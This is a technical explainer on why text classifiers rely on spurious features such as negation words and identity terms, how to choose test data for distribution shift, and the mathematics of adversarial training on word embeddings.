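# Adversarial training and input-reconstruction losses for making text classifiers robust to distribution shift

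## Spurious features and the two training methods

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as toxic or not toxic. It learns from labelled examples and usually does well on new examples from the same source, but its accuracy often falls on text from other sources. One common reason is that the classifier relies on a property of the text that was correlated with a label in the training data but is not correlated with it in general.

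Researchers have tried to address this with two changes to the training procedure. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters the training inputs, within a limit, to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier trains on both the original and the altered inputs. An input-reconstruction loss trains the network to recover its input while it learns to classify.

### Training a text classifier

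Neural networks work on numbers, so the software first splits the text into words or word pieces and looks up a vector, called an *embedding*, for each one. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a small neural classifier on film reviews, using 50-number embeddings that started out random and changed during training. An *encoder*, which makes up most of the network, combines the embeddings into a *representation* of the whole text, in which each word's contribution depends on the words around it. A *classification head*, often a single layer, converts the representation into one probability per label.

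Few people now train an encoder from scratch. They start with one already *pretrained* on a large body of unlabelled text, attach a new head, and continue training on the labelled examples (*fine-tuning*). Two encoders recur throughout this research: BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 reworking of BERT with more text and longer training. Both learned mainly by masked language modelling (MLM), in which the network predicts words that have been hidden in a passage.

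Fine-tuning normally means *standard training*, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is usually the negative log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. All examples have equal weight.

### Negation words and identity terms

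A *core feature* is a property of the text that determines the label wherever people use the classifier. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but not in all the data people will use the classifier on.

Negation is a standard example of a spurious feature. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The core feature is the relation between the two sentences. Two widely used datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, came from crowd workers who read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Negating something is a quick way to write a contradiction. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradicting hypothesis has her "not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation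 Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that, as a result, *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are strong signs of contradiction. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not judge whether they followed from the premises. It classified 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI examples correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets about 35% right.

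Toxicity detection has a similar problem with words for social groups. Research reviewed in *SS-BERT* (2021) found that identity terms appear much more often in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that the imbalance is greater among short comments. Classifiers learn this association. In one example from *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022), a classifier gave the sentence "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. The standard test dataset is CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, has labels for mentions of eight groups, including Muslim, Black and female.

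A network does not necessarily rely on a correlation that exists in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for reliance by editing the text. A language model proposed patterns, a statistical test kept those correlated with a label, and another language model edited sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then dropped, the classifier had been using the pattern. Of ten patterns in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Three patterns tied to contradiction changed BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. Neither network used one pattern (*always* or *every* in the premise, *never* or *no* in the hypothesis), although it had an odds ratio of 10 in the data.

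RoBERTa's stronger pretraining did not help in this way on CivilComments. Both models used all ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found there, six of which contain identity terms. On the worst combination of label and identity group, BERT scored 59.0% and RoBERTa 55.7%, though BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%. The edits usually removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for any single pattern, but these encoders clearly still rely on spurious features in 2026.

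### Why standard training uses a spurious feature

Standard training uses any information a feature carries about the label. Kaushik and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical methods don't distinguish spurious associations from other associations.

A little calculus shows the mechanism. Suppose the head has a weight w that raises the score for contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a negation word. Let aᵢ be 1 if example i has such a word and 0 otherwise, let pᵢ be the probability the classifier gives to contradiction, and let cᵢ be 1 if contradiction is the correct label and 0 otherwise. Then

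∂L/∂w = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)

While the classifier predicts contradiction too rarely for sentences with negation words, this slope is negative and each training step increases w. w stops increasing when the predicted rate matches the actual rate in the training data. The cause of the high rate, such as a habit of crowd workers, does not affect the slope.

The training loss includes few exceptions to the spurious pattern. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) divides MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether a negation word is present. Of 206,175 training examples, only 1,521 (0.7%) combine negation with entailment. A classifier could do badly on all of them with little effect on its average loss.

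The BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned to convergence correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, including the rare ones. On new examples, its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group. So the model had fitted the exceptions in the training data in some way that did not carry over to new ones. Stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy only to 66.0%.

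### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference in distribution between the training data and the data people later use the classifier on. It covers at least three situations, and a method that helps in one may do nothing in another.

The inputs can change while the rule that maps text to labels stays the same. For example, one of MultiNLI's two test sets draws its sentences from genres absent from the training data, so the vocabulary and style differ even though contradiction is defined the same way.

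The relation between a feature and the label can change. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviewers who like pizza and dislike sushi. A sentiment classifier that learns to treat *pizza* as praise will fail on reviews by people with other tastes. He distinguishes this from a more extreme case in which words change their meanings. In that case even core features stop working, and it is hard to see how any method that trains only on the old data could help.

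Distribution shift can occur when the proportions of groups in the data change. Sagawa and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture of groups and assume that later data contains the same groups in different proportions, with the distribution of text within each group unchanged. *WILDS* classifies the shift in CivilComments as this type.

When the label and the spurious feature define the groups, some changes in group sizes also change the relation between the feature and the label. If the toxic share of comments that mention Muslims halves, both the group sizes and the relation between the mention and the label change. If toxic and harmless comments that mention Muslims both double in number, the group sizes change but the relation stays the same. A classifier that is less accurate on those comments than on others will still lose average accuracy, because they make up a larger share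 of the data.

### The dispute over what counts as spurious

The definitions above do not give a way to tell which features are spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) gave the broadest answer in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. Their example is the word *amazing* in film reviews. It is correlated with positive reviews, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every label should be equally likely given any single word.

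They back this with a model of how biased data arise. Suppose an annotator starts from unbiased examples with two labels, and whenever feature i appears with label 0, discards the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples that remain, the probability of label 1 given the feature is 1/(2 − r): one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more data the same way does not bring the figure back to one half. It only makes the deviation easier to detect. A test on SNLI turned up a great many such deviations, including for dull words like *for* and *to*. When Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a network fine-tuned on SNLI, the words most tied to a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points over the words least tied to it. (They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural.)

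Eisenstein replied with a toy grammar in which each sentence has a target, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / delicious". Correlations with sentiment arise in three ways.

- The target predicts sentiment when reviewers favour some dishes. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the reverse pairings (1 − α)/4 each, so *pizza* goes with praise at a rate of (1 + α)/2.
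- The verb predicts sentiment when negation is commoner in one kind of review. Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences, and β₋ the share of negative ones, that do without negation; the verb is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋.
- The adjective predicts sentiment unless β₊ = 1 − β₋.

The verb and adjective are both uninformative only if β₊ and β₋ each equal one half, which would require reviewers to write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". If nine sentences in ten avoid negation, *delicious* signals praise 90% of the time, even if no annotator is biased. Whatever the values of α and β, changing the dish does not affect the sentiment, while changing the adjective flips it. Only the correlation with the dish is a plausible threat, and singling it out requires knowledge about food reviews. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires such domain knowledge.

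The sweeping definition has another problem. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) constructs a training set of four phrases, in which *very good* and *not bad* are positive and *very bad* and *not good* are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so by that definition the set has no spurious features. A classifier can still memorise the word pairs and then label *not very good* as positive because it contains *very good*. Balancing word pairs as well would leave the same problem with longer combinations, and once every combination is balanced, the classifier has nothing left to learn.

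Eisenstein's position seems stronger. A correlation in the data is a reason to examine a feature, and the test from Gardner and colleagues is a good way to find candidates, but it cannot determine what a classifier should ignore. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as negation words. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise that says the differential compounds over time, but if *not* is blanked out, nobody can tell whether the two conflict. A good NLI classifier therefore uses negation words but does not predict contradiction from them alone, and a training method that made it ignore *not* would be a failure.

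### The idea behind each method

Small changes to an input can flip a neural network's prediction, and adversarial training tries to prevent this. During training, an algorithm searches for a change that raises the loss and is no larger than a fixed *perturbation radius* ε, and the classifier learns to predict the original label despite the change. Because words are discrete and cannot be changed by tiny amounts, some methods alter their embeddings instead, while others swap characters or words, or rephrase the sentence. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) surveys both kinds of method. The hope is that a classifier whose predictions are stable around each training example will also be stable on new text, but nothing in the procedure identifies the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues found little research on whether robustness to perturbed inputs carries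 over to natural shifts, and the image-recognition work they cite suggests that it may carry over only slightly or not at all.

A reconstruction loss affects what information the representation retains. Under standard training, the encoder can discard anything that is not needed to predict the labels. If negation words predict contradiction well enough, for example, it may discard the finer relation between the two sentences. The reconstruction loss is low only when the network can recover its input, or the hidden parts of it. The most common reconstruction task for text is masked language modelling, so in practice the method often amounts to continuing pretraining during fine-tuning. The added loss makes the encoder more likely to keep core features, but also spurious ones such as identity terms, since both are part of the input. The classification head still trains on the average classification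 loss, so any gain has to come from the head using core features that it would otherwise have lacked.

### Other meanings of "adversarial"

*Adversarial training* here means training on inputs that an algorithm has perturbed to raise the loss. An *adversarial split*, which is used for evaluation, divides one dataset so that the training and test parts differ as much as possible, without perturbing any text. Dataset builders also use *adversarial filtering*, which, as Schwartz and Stanovsky describe it, deletes the examples that a model solves easily.

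Readers are most likely to confuse adversarial training with methods that remove an attribute from the representation. In the adversarial version of these methods, a second network learns to predict the attribute, such as the mention of a religion, from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Some papers also call this adversarial training, but it doesn't perturb inputs, and someone must name the attribute beforehand. Removal is also a problem when the attribute is a necessary feature. Joshi and colleagues found that removing such features from the representation significantly hurts performance. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) explain that removal often takes out information the task needs because spurious features are closely entangled with the rest of the sentence's representation.

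## Choosing the test data

Adversarial training and reconstruction losses are meant to help on text that differs from the training data, so a test on similar text can miss most of the benefit. For example, entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of MultiNLI's training data. If they make up the same share of a test set, a method that raises accuracy on them by 20 percentage points raises average accuracy by only 0.14 points, which few people would notice.

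The meaning of a test score depends on the *test sampling*, which is how researchers chose the test examples. They can divide one corpus in various ways, collect new text, or build a test around a suspected weakness.

### Standard and random splits

Most datasets come with a *standard split*, a fixed division into a training part for fitting the model, a development part for choosing settings and a test part for reporting scores. Because everyone uses the same split, scores from different papers are comparable.

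Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, argued that one such division is not enough to rank systems. Researchers compete on the same test examples and rarely publish experiments that show no improvement, so some published improvements may hold only for those examples. They checked this on part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The usual data are Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank corpus, with sections 00–18 for training, 19–21 for development and 22–24 for testing. Of nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, they got six to run. On the standard split, the six ranked in the same order as in the published results, and every difference between two taggers was statistically significant.

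Gorman and Bedrick then made twenty *random splits*, each assigning 80% of the sentences to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing by chance. The taggers' ranking mostly held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over another tagger, LAPOS, did not. The Stanford tagger had won by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, but it was significantly better on only one of the twenty random splits and did worse on two. On OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with fresh annotation, it was never significantly better and did worse on fourteen. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that anyone who claims a new best system should also test it on several random splits.

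All this concerns text from a single source. Shuffling sentences makes the test set even more like the training set, and overall performance was slightly higher on the random splits. Gorman and Bedrick explain the difference using the word *asbestos*, which occurs fifteen times in one training document of the standard split and once in its test set. A random split would spread those sentences across both sets.

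A random split also spreads spurious features across the training and test data. If crowd workers wrote contradictions by adding *not*, the habit appears in both parts, and a classifier that relies on it scores well. Researchers can use random splits to check whether a ranking depends on one particular split and whether a new training method lowers accuracy on familiar text, but not whether the method helps under distribution shift.

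### Heuristic and adversarial splits

A researcher with only one corpus can still make the test data unlike the training data by using a *heuristic split*, which divides the corpus by a simple rule. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) put all sentences above a length threshold, about 10% of the data, into the test set. When they held out sentences of a few randomly chosen lengths, scores stayed close to those on the standard split. Holding out the sentences with the rarest words lowered scores considerably, though less than the length threshold did.

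A rule like this tests only the difference its author thought of. An *adversarial split* instead looks for a large difference of any kind. Søgaard and colleagues measured difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Finding the division with the greatest distance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large datasets, so they used an approximation:

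1. Build a *ball tree* over the texts, using Wasserstein distances. This data structure groups nearby texts into nested clusters, which makes it quick to look up a text's neighbours.
2. Pick one text at random as the *centroid*.
3. Find its k nearest neighbours and make them the test set. (In the published pseudocode the centroid goes into the test set too.)
4. Train and validate the model on everything else, then score it on the test set.
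5. Repeat with new random centroids and average the scores. The published figures average five runs.

The test set is a group of similar texts excluded from training. It is not necessarily the hardest such group, because the centroid is chosen at random and may land in a crowded region, where many similar texts remain for training. On two of the study's seven tasks, the length rule produced lower scores than the adversarial splits.

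Measuring similarity between texts inside the classifier can bring the test data closer to the hardest case. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) split two hate-speech datasets by the internal features of language models, and the resulting scores seemed to approximate worst-case performance. No single surface property of the texts clearly predicted how hard a split was. This is a reason to distrust heuristic splits as a general test, because splits based only on length or vocabulary may miss the difference that causes the errors.

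### New samples

Gorman and Bedrick assumed that the corpus represents the text people care about, which Søgaard and colleagues disputed. They argued that two systems should be compared on text that users would expect both to handle, such as articles from another newspaper or tweets from the day after the training data ends. This requires a *new sample*, which is test data collected separately from the training corpus.

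They compared new samples with the various splits on seven tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they trained the tagger on the Wall Street Journal, and the new sample was news from Xinhua, the Chinese agency. Two were *probing* tasks, which test what information a representation contains. Both used BERT representations of sentences from a book corpus, and the new sample came from other books on Project Gutenberg. One was a word-classification task, and the other was to detect whether two neighbouring words (a *bigram*) had been swapped. For headline generation, emoji prediction and news classification, the new sample was later text from the same source. The remaining task was to estimate how much human editing a machine translation would need, and its new sample was a second test set from the same competition.

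The Treebank's test sentences and the new sample were both fairly similar to the Treebank's development sentences. A simple linear classifier using common words could distinguish the development sentences from the test sentences with 64% accuracy, and the development sentences from the new sample with 69% accuracy.

Random guessing is right more often on some tasks than on others, so Søgaard and colleagues reported *error reduction*:

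r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's score and p_b is the baseline score, which comes from random guessing (or, for headlines, from copying the input sentence). A perfect system has r = 1, a system that matches the baseline has r = 0, and a worse one has a negative r. The table gives r for every task except translation quality, for which it gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

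| Task | Standard split | Random splits | Longest sentences | Adversarial splits | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Swapped bigram | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| News classification | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
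| Emoji prediction | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The swapped-bigram task has the largest gap. Guessing is right half the time, so p_b = 0.5 and p_s = 0.5 + 0.5r. Accuracy is therefore about 90% on random splits (r = 0.808) and about 73% on the new samples (r = 0.450). The classifier's error rate on other books is nearly three times its error rate on random splits. Accuracy on the length-based and adversarial splits is about 85%, which is closer to 73% but still much too high.

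Random splits overestimated performance on the new sample in all seven tasks, length-based splits in five and adversarial splits in four. Søgaard and colleagues report an average squared gap between the estimate and the actual result of 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based ones and 0.011 for adversarial ones. (They print 0.179 for standard splits, but the five scores in their table give about 0.050.) The small advantage of adversarial over length-based splits comes from the translation row, which uses different units from the rest. Without it, both average about 0.014. So the study is decent evidence that biased splits estimate performance on new data better than random ones, but weak evidence that the adversarial procedure does so better than a simple length threshold.

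How the test data is sampled can also change which system looks better. The tagger in the study ended in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses all the tags in a sentence jointly. On random splits, the tagger scored 0.962 with this layer and 0.952 without it. On the Xinhua sample, it scored 0.927 with the layer and 0.930 without it, a difference that Søgaard and colleagues report as significant. Anyone who chose by random splits would have kept a layer that slightly lowered the score on new text. This is only one reversal, and it occurred on the one task where they concede that differences between annotators could explain the results.

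Søgaard and colleagues compared only ways of sampling test data. They did not try adversarial training or a reconstruction loss, so their results can inform how to test these methods but do not show whether either works.

Part of the gap between old and new text is due to time alone. In one experiment, three headline generators were trained on equal amounts of news and tested on 2004 headlines using ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs with the real headline. Copying the input sentence scored 0.110. Training on news from 1999–2003 raised this to 0.208, but training on news from 1994–1998 raised it only to 0.161, so about half the gain disappeared when the training data was five years older. One change was that newspapers had moved from writing *U.S.* to *US*.

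Collecting and labelling new text is expensive, but many tasks already have several datasets, so a researcher can train on all but one and test on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. It measured ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.997 on test sets from the same sources as its training data, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

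### Later answers to the dispute

Szymański and Gorman (2020) kept the random divisions but changed the statistics in their follow-up, *Is the Best Better?*. They divided each corpus into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this twenty times. From the scores they estimated the probability that one tagger beats another or that the two are practically equivalent. For LAPOS and the Stanford tagger, the estimated probability of equivalence was above 80%. They add that such estimates are valid only if the datasets are a representative sample of a coherent population. Søgaard and colleagues replied that their own seven tasks show that this assumption is far from true. It looks especially doubtful here because the two corpora were again the Penn Treebank and OntoNotes, which share much of their text.

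Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, favored random splits, at least for their own task. They studied morphological segmentation, which divides words into meaningful parts (*avocado* + *s*), in 19 languages with four kinds of model. For each language, they set aside part of the dataset, then divided the rest into training and evaluation parts either randomly or adversarially. When they chose the set-aside part at random, scores from random splits predicted the scores on it almost perfectly. This is nearly guaranteed, because all the parts then come from the same shuffled dataset. When they made the set-aside part as different as possible from the rest, the predicted F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, were off by 0.15 on average with random splits and 0.09 with adversarial splits.

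So when the later data really differ, Liu and Dorr's results agree with Søgaard's on how far performance will fall. But the four models' ranking on the evaluation part matched their ranking on the set-aside data slightly more often with random splits (91.5% of the time) than with non-random ones (90.3%). When the set-aside data were deliberately different, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%.

This matters for comparing training methods, where the question is usually which of two is better. But there is little evidence about rankings on either side. Søgaard and colleagues report one reversal. Liu and Dorr's best model led the next by at least 0.12 on average, so any sensible test would have ranked it first. They also counted the two most common orders as one because the middle models were so close. Their set-aside data came from the same datasets, so none of it was a new sample in the sense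 used here, and they decline to extend their conclusion to other tasks.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A new sample can show that accuracy has fallen, but not why. Researchers who suspect a particular spurious feature can mark which test examples contain it and measure accuracy separately for each group. A group is usually one combination of class label and feature, such as harmless comments that mention a religion. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these accuracies.

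Suppose a toxicity classifier meets 1,000 comments, as in this invented example:

| Group | Comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no identity term | 800 | 95% |
| Harmless, identity term | 50 | 60% |
| Toxic, no identity term | 100 | 80% |
| Toxic, identity term | 50 | 90% |

The average accuracy is 91.5% and the worst-group accuracy is 60%. If a new training method raises the worst-group accuracy by 20 points, to 80%, the average rises by one point.

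The measure also has a useful guarantee. If later data contain the groups in proportions q_g, and the classifier's accuracy within each group stays the same, the overall accuracy is

Σ_g q_g · acc_g ≥ min_g acc_g

An average is never lower than its smallest term, so accuracy on any mixture of these groups is at least the worst-group accuracy. On a forum where half the comments are harmless and contain an identity term, and the other half are harmless and contain none, the example classifier would get 77.5% right.

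The floor no longer holds if the text within a group changes, for instance when people start to talk about a religion in new ways. It also covers only labelled features, so groups defined by identity would not isolate the four CivilComments patterns from Ravuru and Srivastava that contain no identity term. The worst group is also often one of the smallest, so its measured accuracy is noisy.

### Diagnostic sets

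When a spurious feature is too rare in ordinary data to measure by group, researchers write examples for it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this for natural language inference with HANS, released in 2019. HANS tests whether a classifier predicts entailment merely because the hypothesis repeats words or phrases from the premise. In a typical example, the premise is "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The judge thanked the lawyer". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow.

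In half of the HANS examples the premise does entail the hypothesis, so a classifier that relies entirely on word overlap gets 50% overall, with near-perfect accuracy on that half and near zero on the other. Any report of results should give both accuracies, because a method that only makes the classifier more reluctant to predict entailment will improve accuracy on the non-entailment examples and reduce it on the entailment examples.

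Another way to find material for such sets, described in Wang and colleagues' survey of robustness research, is to sort a classifier's mistakes by probable cause and write new examples for each cause. Either way, a diagnostic set can clearly reveal only the weaknesses it was built to test. Failure on HANS is good evidence that a classifier relies on one particular shortcut, but a classifier that succeeds may still rely on others. Because the HANS sentences come from templates, neither result indicates how often the shortcut causes errors in real text.

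### Accuracy under attack

The last kind of test data depends on the classifier itself. An attack program takes a test input and searches for a permitted change, to the text or its embeddings, that makes the classifier wrong. If B(xᵢ) is the set of permitted versions of text xᵢ, including xᵢ itself, then *accuracy under attack* is

(1/n) Σᵢ min over x′ in B(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

where f(x′) is the predicted label and the bracket is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. An example counts as correct only if every permitted version is. No program can try every rewording of a sentence, so in practice the measured figure is an upper limit, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

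The formula assumes that every permitted change leaves the correct label the same, but with text this is often false. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a significant portion of the altered examples from several existing techniques had a different correct label, or one that human raters disagreed about. The classifier is then marked wrong for a correct answer. When the changes are made to embeddings instead, the altered vectors usually don't correspond to any possible text.

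Accuracy under attack is a natural measure for a filter that users are expected to evade. It is poor evidence about distribution shift, especially for adversarial training, which optimises something very close to it. Even the gain against attacks may be limited to the kinds used in training, since some studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that language models may not generalise to unseen attack patterns. A fair test therefore includes an attack that was not used in training.

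It also helps to include test sets with small edits that change the correct label, to check that the classifier changes its answer too. A classifier that ignores all small changes will do well under attack but will also ignore an added *not*. Wang and colleagues regard these tests as complementary to those in which small edits leave the label unchanged. For adversarial training, they check whether the training has made the classifier too insensitive to small changes.

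### Matching the test to the question

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024, including those in the dispute over random splits. They conclude that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Søgaard took part in the dispute, so the review is not independent, but its conclusion is milder than his position in 2020 and fits the evidence better. A random split, for example, is a reasonable test of whether a tagger will work on more text from the same newspaper.

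The review also warns against reusing the test data to make decisions, and recommends separate data for tuning. Both training methods have settings to choose, such as the perturbation radius ε and the weight of the reconstruction loss. If a researcher picks the value that does best on the new sample, the final score partly reflects that choice, and a fair estimate requires collecting another sample.

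The table below pairs questions about a training method with the test data that can answer them.

| Question | Test data | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method cost accuracy on familiar text? | Standard split | One division may favour one method |
| Does the ranking depend on how the corpus was divided? | Repeated random splits | Spurious features remain predictive |
| Does the classifier cope with one known change, such as longer texts? | Heuristic split | Other changes go untested |
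| Roughly how far might accuracy fall, if only one corpus exists? | Several adversarial splits | The estimate can err in either direction |
| How well will the classifier do on the text users bring? | New samples, or whole datasets left out of training | Costly, and does not reveal the cause of errors |
| Does the classifier still rely on a feature that someone has named? | Group-labelled set, scored by worst-group accuracy | Needs labels for the feature, and small groups are noisy |
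| Does it use one particular shortcut? | Diagnostic set such as HANS | Artificial text, and other shortcuts go untested |
| Can someone mislead it on purpose? | Attacked inputs, scored by accuracy under attack | Depends on the attack, and some changes alter the correct label |
| Does it still notice small changes that matter? | Edited examples with a new correct label | Covers only the edits that someone wrote |

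## Adversarial training on word embeddings

Where standard training minimises the average loss on the training texts, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that a small change to each text can cause:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text represented by its embeddings, δᵢ is a perturbation that adds a small number to every entry, and ‖δᵢ‖ is the size of that perturbation. The average over the training texts estimates the expected value over all texts from the same source. The inner maximisation is over perturbations within radius ε and selects the one that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss under that perturbation. The label yᵢ stays fixed, on the assumption that no permitted perturbation changes the correct answer.

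Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a neural network, so the algorithms below all approximate it. They differ mainly in how much computation the search takes and whether it needs the label.

### Why researchers perturb embeddings

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) perturbs the embeddings because words themselves cannot change by tiny amounts. Using embeddings also makes it easy to find a direction that increases the loss, because backpropagation, which computes the slope of the loss for each parameter during training, can compute it for each embedding in the same pass.

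Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, had another reason to perturb embeddings rather than replace words. Because a word's meaning depends on its context, they saw no clear way for a program to replace words and preserve the label without people checking the results. They perturbed only the word-piece embeddings and left the position embeddings unchanged.

A perturbed embedding usually matches no word, so nobody can type such an input, and Miyato and colleagues presented the method only as a *regulariser* (a way to reduce overfitting), not as a defence against attackers. People also can't read the perturbed text to check that its label is still correct. Barham and Feizi (2019) warn in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* that perturbing every word in a text may make the correct label more likely to flip.

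Barham and Feizi restricted these perturbations by keeping only the largest ones in each text and moving each of those words straight towards one neighbouring word in the embedding space. They judged the results by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text a higher probability. The original film reviews scored 117.9, reviews with ordinary embedding perturbations 122.5, and reviews with the restricted perturbations 119.0. They report little or no loss in the classifier's performance. The restriction therefore helps people inspect the perturbations but does not make the classifier more accurate.

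### A single gradient step

The cheapest approximation treats the loss as a straight line near the input. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ

The best choice of δ depends on how we measure its size. The *L2 norm* is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Under an L2 limit, the loss rises fastest along the gradient, so δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂. The *L∞ norm* is the largest absolute value of any entry. Under an L∞ limit, every entry can move by the full ε, so each moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which gives δ = ε sign(g).

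Take an embedding with only two entries, a gradient of (3, 4) and ε = 0.5. The gradient has length 5.

- The L2 perturbation is 0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.3, 0.4), which raises the loss by about 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5.
- The L∞ perturbation is (0.5, 0.5), which raises it by about 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5.

The L∞ perturbation does more damage mostly because it is bigger. Its length is 0.71, and shrinking it to 0.5 reduces the rise to about 2.47.

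Miyato and colleagues used the L2 version. At each training step they computed the perturbation from the current parameters, treated it as a constant, and minimised the loss on the original embeddings plus the loss on the perturbed ones.

Adversarial perturbations differ from random noise, which barely affects the loss because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the gradient. An average IMDB film review had 239 words with 256 numbers each, or about 61,000 entries, so the part of a random perturbation that lies along the gradient is typically about 1/250 of the perturbation's length. On these reviews, the error rate was 7.39% with standard training, 7.20% with random noise as a control, and 6.21% with adversarial perturbations.

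### The penalty on a linear classifier's weights

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution, and it makes clear what the objective penalises. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w · x + b. The *margin* y(w · x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and larger when the classifier is more confident. A perturbation changes it to

y(w · x + b) + y w · δ

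Only the last term depends on δ. Whenever δ is within the limit, so is −δ, so the sign of y makes no difference. The lowest possible value of the last term is −ε times the largest value that w · u can take for any vector u of size 1 or less. That largest value is by definition the *dual norm* of w, written ‖w‖\*. The worst-case margin is therefore

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y(w · (x + δ) + b) = y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖\*

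The dual norm is the L2 length of w if the limit on δ is an L2 norm, and the sum of the absolute weights if the limit is an L∞ norm. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin rises, so the perturbation that minimizes the margin also maximizes the loss. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is thus standard training with ε‖w‖\* subtracted from every margin.

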